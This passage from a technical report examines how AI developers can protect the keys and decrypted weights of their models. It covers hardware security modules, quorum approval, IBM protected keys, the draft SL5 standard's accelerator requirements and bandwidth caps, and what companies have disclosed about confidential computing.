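The module also has to be part of the decision to release the key. If the broker checks the evidence and the module unwraps whatever the broker sends, an intruder in the broker can get a key unwrapped without an approved measurement. Some products combine the check with the unwrapping. The data security company Fortanix (2025) announced a system for NVIDIA GPUs in which a hardware security module controls the release of keys and the evidence covers several components at once.

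A developer with a module that cannot check attestation could do the last step by hand. On CloudHSM, the module would unwrap the data key internally and then wrap it under the virtual machine's public key, with approvals for both operations. But if the data key is marked "wrap with trusted", the security officer first has to mark that public key as trusted. If a virtual machine creates a new key pair at every start, the officer would have to mark each new public key, so this method suits occasional loading better than a large fleet.

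### IBM's protected keys

IBM's mainframes hide the data key from the operating system by converting it into a protected key, which is encrypted under a key that belongs to the mainframe's firmware. The processor's AES circuits, called CPACF, can use this protected key. IBM distinguishes protected keys from clear keys, which are plaintext, and secure keys, which are encrypted under the module's master key and work only in the module.

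IBM describes how its z/OS operating system converts a secure key into a protected one:

1. A program asks the system's cryptographic service to decrypt data with a named key.
2. The service looks for a protected copy from an earlier request and uses it if there is one.
3. Otherwise, it checks the key's access profile. If there is no profile, or the profile does not allow conversion, it refuses.
4. The module decrypts the key under its master key and passes the plaintext to the firmware.
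5. The firmware encrypts the key under its own key and returns only this encrypted form to the operating system.
6. The service keeps the protected key for later requests.

The plaintext key leaves the module's casing in step 4 but is never exposed to the operating system. IBM's *A Synopsis of z Systems Crypto Hardware* (2020) notes that a protected key does not rely on tamper-resistant hardware in the way a secure key does. The firmware stores its own key in a reserved part of memory that neither applications nor the operating system can access. The developer therefore has to trust the mainframe's firmware as well as the module.

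Linux on the same machines can make a protected key in several ways, some less safe than others. According to IBM's *Protected key device driver*, the module can generate a random secure key and the system can convert it to a protected key, so the data key never has to be in ordinary memory. A program can also supply a clear key, which has to be in memory during the conversion. Converting a clear key directly requires a setting that permits AES key imports, and the developer should leave this setting off on any system that handles weights.

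Protected keys do not hide the decrypted weights. IBM's *Pervasive encryption and protected key cryptography* describes how Linux can encrypt whole disks with protected keys, and any program allowed to read files on such a disk receives decrypted data.

None of the steps that IBM lists requires a person's approval. A developer that wanted a quorum would have to add one elsewhere, such as for changes to the access profile.

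Unlike a plaintext key, a protected key works only for the instance of the operating system that created it, and it stops working when that instance shuts down. The firmware makes a new key whenever the partition (the section of the mainframe in which the system runs) restarts. According to IBM's *CPACF operation (protected key)*, restarting the AES unit also invalidates existing protected keys, and programs still using them may crash. If the developer suspects an intruder, staff can withdraw permission to convert the key and then restart the system. This makes any copy of the protected key useless, but the intruder can still use any weights already decrypted.

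### Decrypting only inside the accelerator

Mainframes rarely run large AI models, so a developer would prefer an accelerator that handles the data key in a similar way. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as part of a wider set of rules. SL5, or Security Level 5, is a term from RAND's 2024 report on model weights. It means security that could plausibly stop the world's most capable intelligence services in their top-priority operations. The draft compares such an operation to 1,000 skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion.

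The draft, version 0.1, covers measures that take years to prepare and aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Four of its requirements concern the data key.

The developer decides which operations need dual authorization, emphasizing those that involve the weights or the keys protecting them. At least one of the two people must be a custodian, the role with the strictest background checks. The draft accepts either split knowledge or a workflow in which several people approve, so both nShield's shares and CloudHSM's signatures could qualify.

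A 3-of-5 card set involves more people than the draft requires, but the module does not distinguish custodians from other holders. At least three of the five must be custodians to guarantee that any three holders include a custodian.

**A key store on each accelerator.** Every accelerator that handles the weights keeps its keys in a separate secure component that the host cannot read. The manufacturer also builds in an identity key that lets the accelerator prove to a remote party what it is and which firmware it started.

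The weights arrive encrypted and are decrypted only in the accelerator, which first blocks the host's access to the memory it will use. The accelerator must encrypt the data before it lets the host read anything again. It controls this isolation itself, so a host administrator cannot turn it off. Links between accelerators are also encrypted.

Machines that work directly with the weights sit in a Weight Enclave, an isolated network within one building. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, and larger transfers have to go on encrypted physical media.

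Together, the first three requirements would keep the data key from the host. After dual authorization, a key service could check the accelerator's attestation and encrypt the data key so that only that accelerator's key store could decrypt it. The host would carry the encrypted key and weights but could not decrypt either.

The draft covers hardware security modules only briefly. It requires traffic between buildings to be encrypted by at least two devices in series, from different suppliers, that meet FIPS 140-3 Level 3. It refers to existing government frameworks for other uses of cryptography and does not prescribe smartcards or a particular quorum for the wrapping key.

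### What the bandwidth cap can and cannot stop

Thiergart and colleagues leave the size of the cap open, because it depends on the model and on how long a theft may take before someone notices. The table shows the calculation for a 2 TB model and for a version stored at half a byte per parameter instead of two, which a thief might make to save time, though it would work somewhat less well. The last column assumes four bytes of text per token.

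| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 TB | Time to copy 500 GB | Text that fits through the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days | 31,000 tokens per second |
| 10 Mbit/s | 19 days | 4.6 days | 310,000 tokens per second |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 11 hours | 3.1 million tokens per second |

A cap of 1 Mbit/s would allow a good deal of ordinary use. The draft suggests keeping traffic low, for example by removing a model's reasoning text before its answers leave the enclave. It also says the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that must leave.

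The data key is too small for the cap to stop it from leaving. A thief who had copied the encrypted weights from a backup, or from a drive on its way to another site, would need only that key to decrypt them. The cap therefore protects the decrypted weights inside the enclave, and the accelerator's key store has to protect every encrypted copy outside it.

### How close current chips come

No chip that the draft discusses meets all its requirements. Thiergart and colleagues find that NVIDIA's Blackwell, the generation before the current one, relies on a protected environment in the server's main processor to isolate GPU memory and verify code. The draft requires the accelerator to do both by itself, so that a compromised processor does not expose the weights. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from their threat models, whereas SL5 assumes an attacker who might open the chip.

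Current chips also lack a defense against what the draft calls composition attacks. Even if a hostile host cannot run its own code on the accelerator, it can request permitted operations in an unintended order. Each operation might be harmless alone, but together they could copy the weights to a place the host can read. One possible defense is firmware that accepts operations only in an approved order, as in the research design Ascend-CC (2024), which also does not require trusting the main processor. Developers could also combine the model's operations into a few large programs and check those for leaks, which does not depend on the chip's manufacturer but makes the software harder to build.

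NVIDIA has extended its products since the March 2026 draft. It presents its Rubin chips as the third generation with confidential computing. One rack of the Vera Rubin NVL72 system forms a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the links between them. This matters for large models because no single GPU can hold them, so their weights and intermediate results have to stay protected as they move between chips. NVIDIA says protected systems run at up to 98% of the speed of unprotected ones.

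The security domain still includes the 36 main processors. NVIDIA's overview does not describe GPUs that isolate their memory without the processor's help, or any defense against composition or physical attacks. Rubin seems to improve on Blackwell mainly in scale and in protecting the links, and the draft's main objection may still apply.

A newer option is NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal, introduced on October 21, 2026, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). It lets developers of leading models manage all the software on dedicated servers that belong to a cloud provider, with attestation and hardware isolation. The developer no longer has to trust the cloud provider, but the developer's own administrators control the host. This is a good defense against a dishonest cloud employee. It probably helps less against a dishonest employee of the developer, the usual reason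 for having a quorum, than an accelerator that denies access to its own host.

Many developers also use more than one type of chip. Jang reports in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, and that Anthropic uses them alongside Amazon's chips and NVIDIA's GPUs. OpenAI has arranged to add chips from AMD and Broadcom. If one type of accelerator cannot attest to its state, the developer has to either keep the model off it or release the data key on weaker evidence, in which case an attacker would target the servers with the weaker evidence.

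### What happens after the release

While a model runs, its weights are decrypted inside the accelerator, because the chip multiplies the actual numbers. Thiergart and colleagues state this for computation in general, and NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* acknowledges that models must eventually be decrypted in memory. Memory protection keeps outsiders away from the weights but cannot hide them from the program that uses them. This is true however the keys are managed. If three people approve loading a model that then stays in service for six months, its decrypted weights are in accelerator memory the whole time, even if the smartcards are locked in a safe or lost.

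The quorum cannot take back a data key once it has left the module. If the holders approve a release on Monday and discover on Tuesday that the server has an intruder, they can refuse every later request, but the intruder may already have the key.

How much a developer can still do depends on the destination:

| Destination | Who can read the data key | Who can read the weights | What can still end access to the key |
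|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server | The host's administrators | The host's administrators | Erasing it, if nobody has copied it |
| Confidential virtual machine | Programs and administrators inside it | Programs and administrators inside it | Erasing it, if nobody has copied it |
| IBM mainframe | Firmware | The operating system's administrators | Withdrawing permission and restarting the system |
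| Accelerator that meets the SL5 draft | The accelerator's key store | Approved code on the accelerator | Having the accelerator erase it |

Since the developer cannot take back a key once it leaves the module, it should limit what each key opens. A developer with ten data centers can encrypt each center's copy of the model under a different data key. The extra encryption takes little time and no extra storage, since each site already stores its own copy. A key stolen at one site then opens only that site's files.

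Logging each key release also helps. AWS customers can monitor attested requests in CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service. After a break-in, the developer can use such a log to find which machines received which data keys, and so which keys to replace.

### What AI developers have disclosed

A brief search found no public statement by an AI developer that a hardware security module or a quorum guards the keys to its weights. Such a statement may exist. Developers also have a reason to withhold the details, since an attacker could use them to choose which employees to approach.

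The closest document from a leading developer is the *Confidential Inference Paper* by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, an AI security research company. It divides confidential inference into two aspects, the confidentiality of the model and that of users' data, and lists memory isolation and attestation among the guarantees that a service provider needs. It describes a design, not how Anthropic stores its own keys.

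Security staff from several developers also contributed to the SL5 draft. Its acknowledgments list Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and OpenAI's chief information security officer, with the caveat that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft. These companies therefore know of the proposal, but the list is not evidence that they follow it.

Some companies have disclosed more about where their models run. NVIDIA reports that SpaceXAI and Dell use its confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs to protect model weights on customers' premises. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, plans to use Confidential Bare Metal in its Model Vault service, according to Sina. Deepgram, which makes speech models, works with Fortanix to protect its weights in regulated settings. Fortanix sells key release controlled by a hardware security module, so one may well protect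 Deepgram's keys, but NVIDIA does not mention one in its account of the project.

In all three cases, the weights are on machines that other people own, and the developer needs assurance that the host cannot read them. The cases provide little information about the developer's own data centers, where the people who could misuse a data key are its employees.
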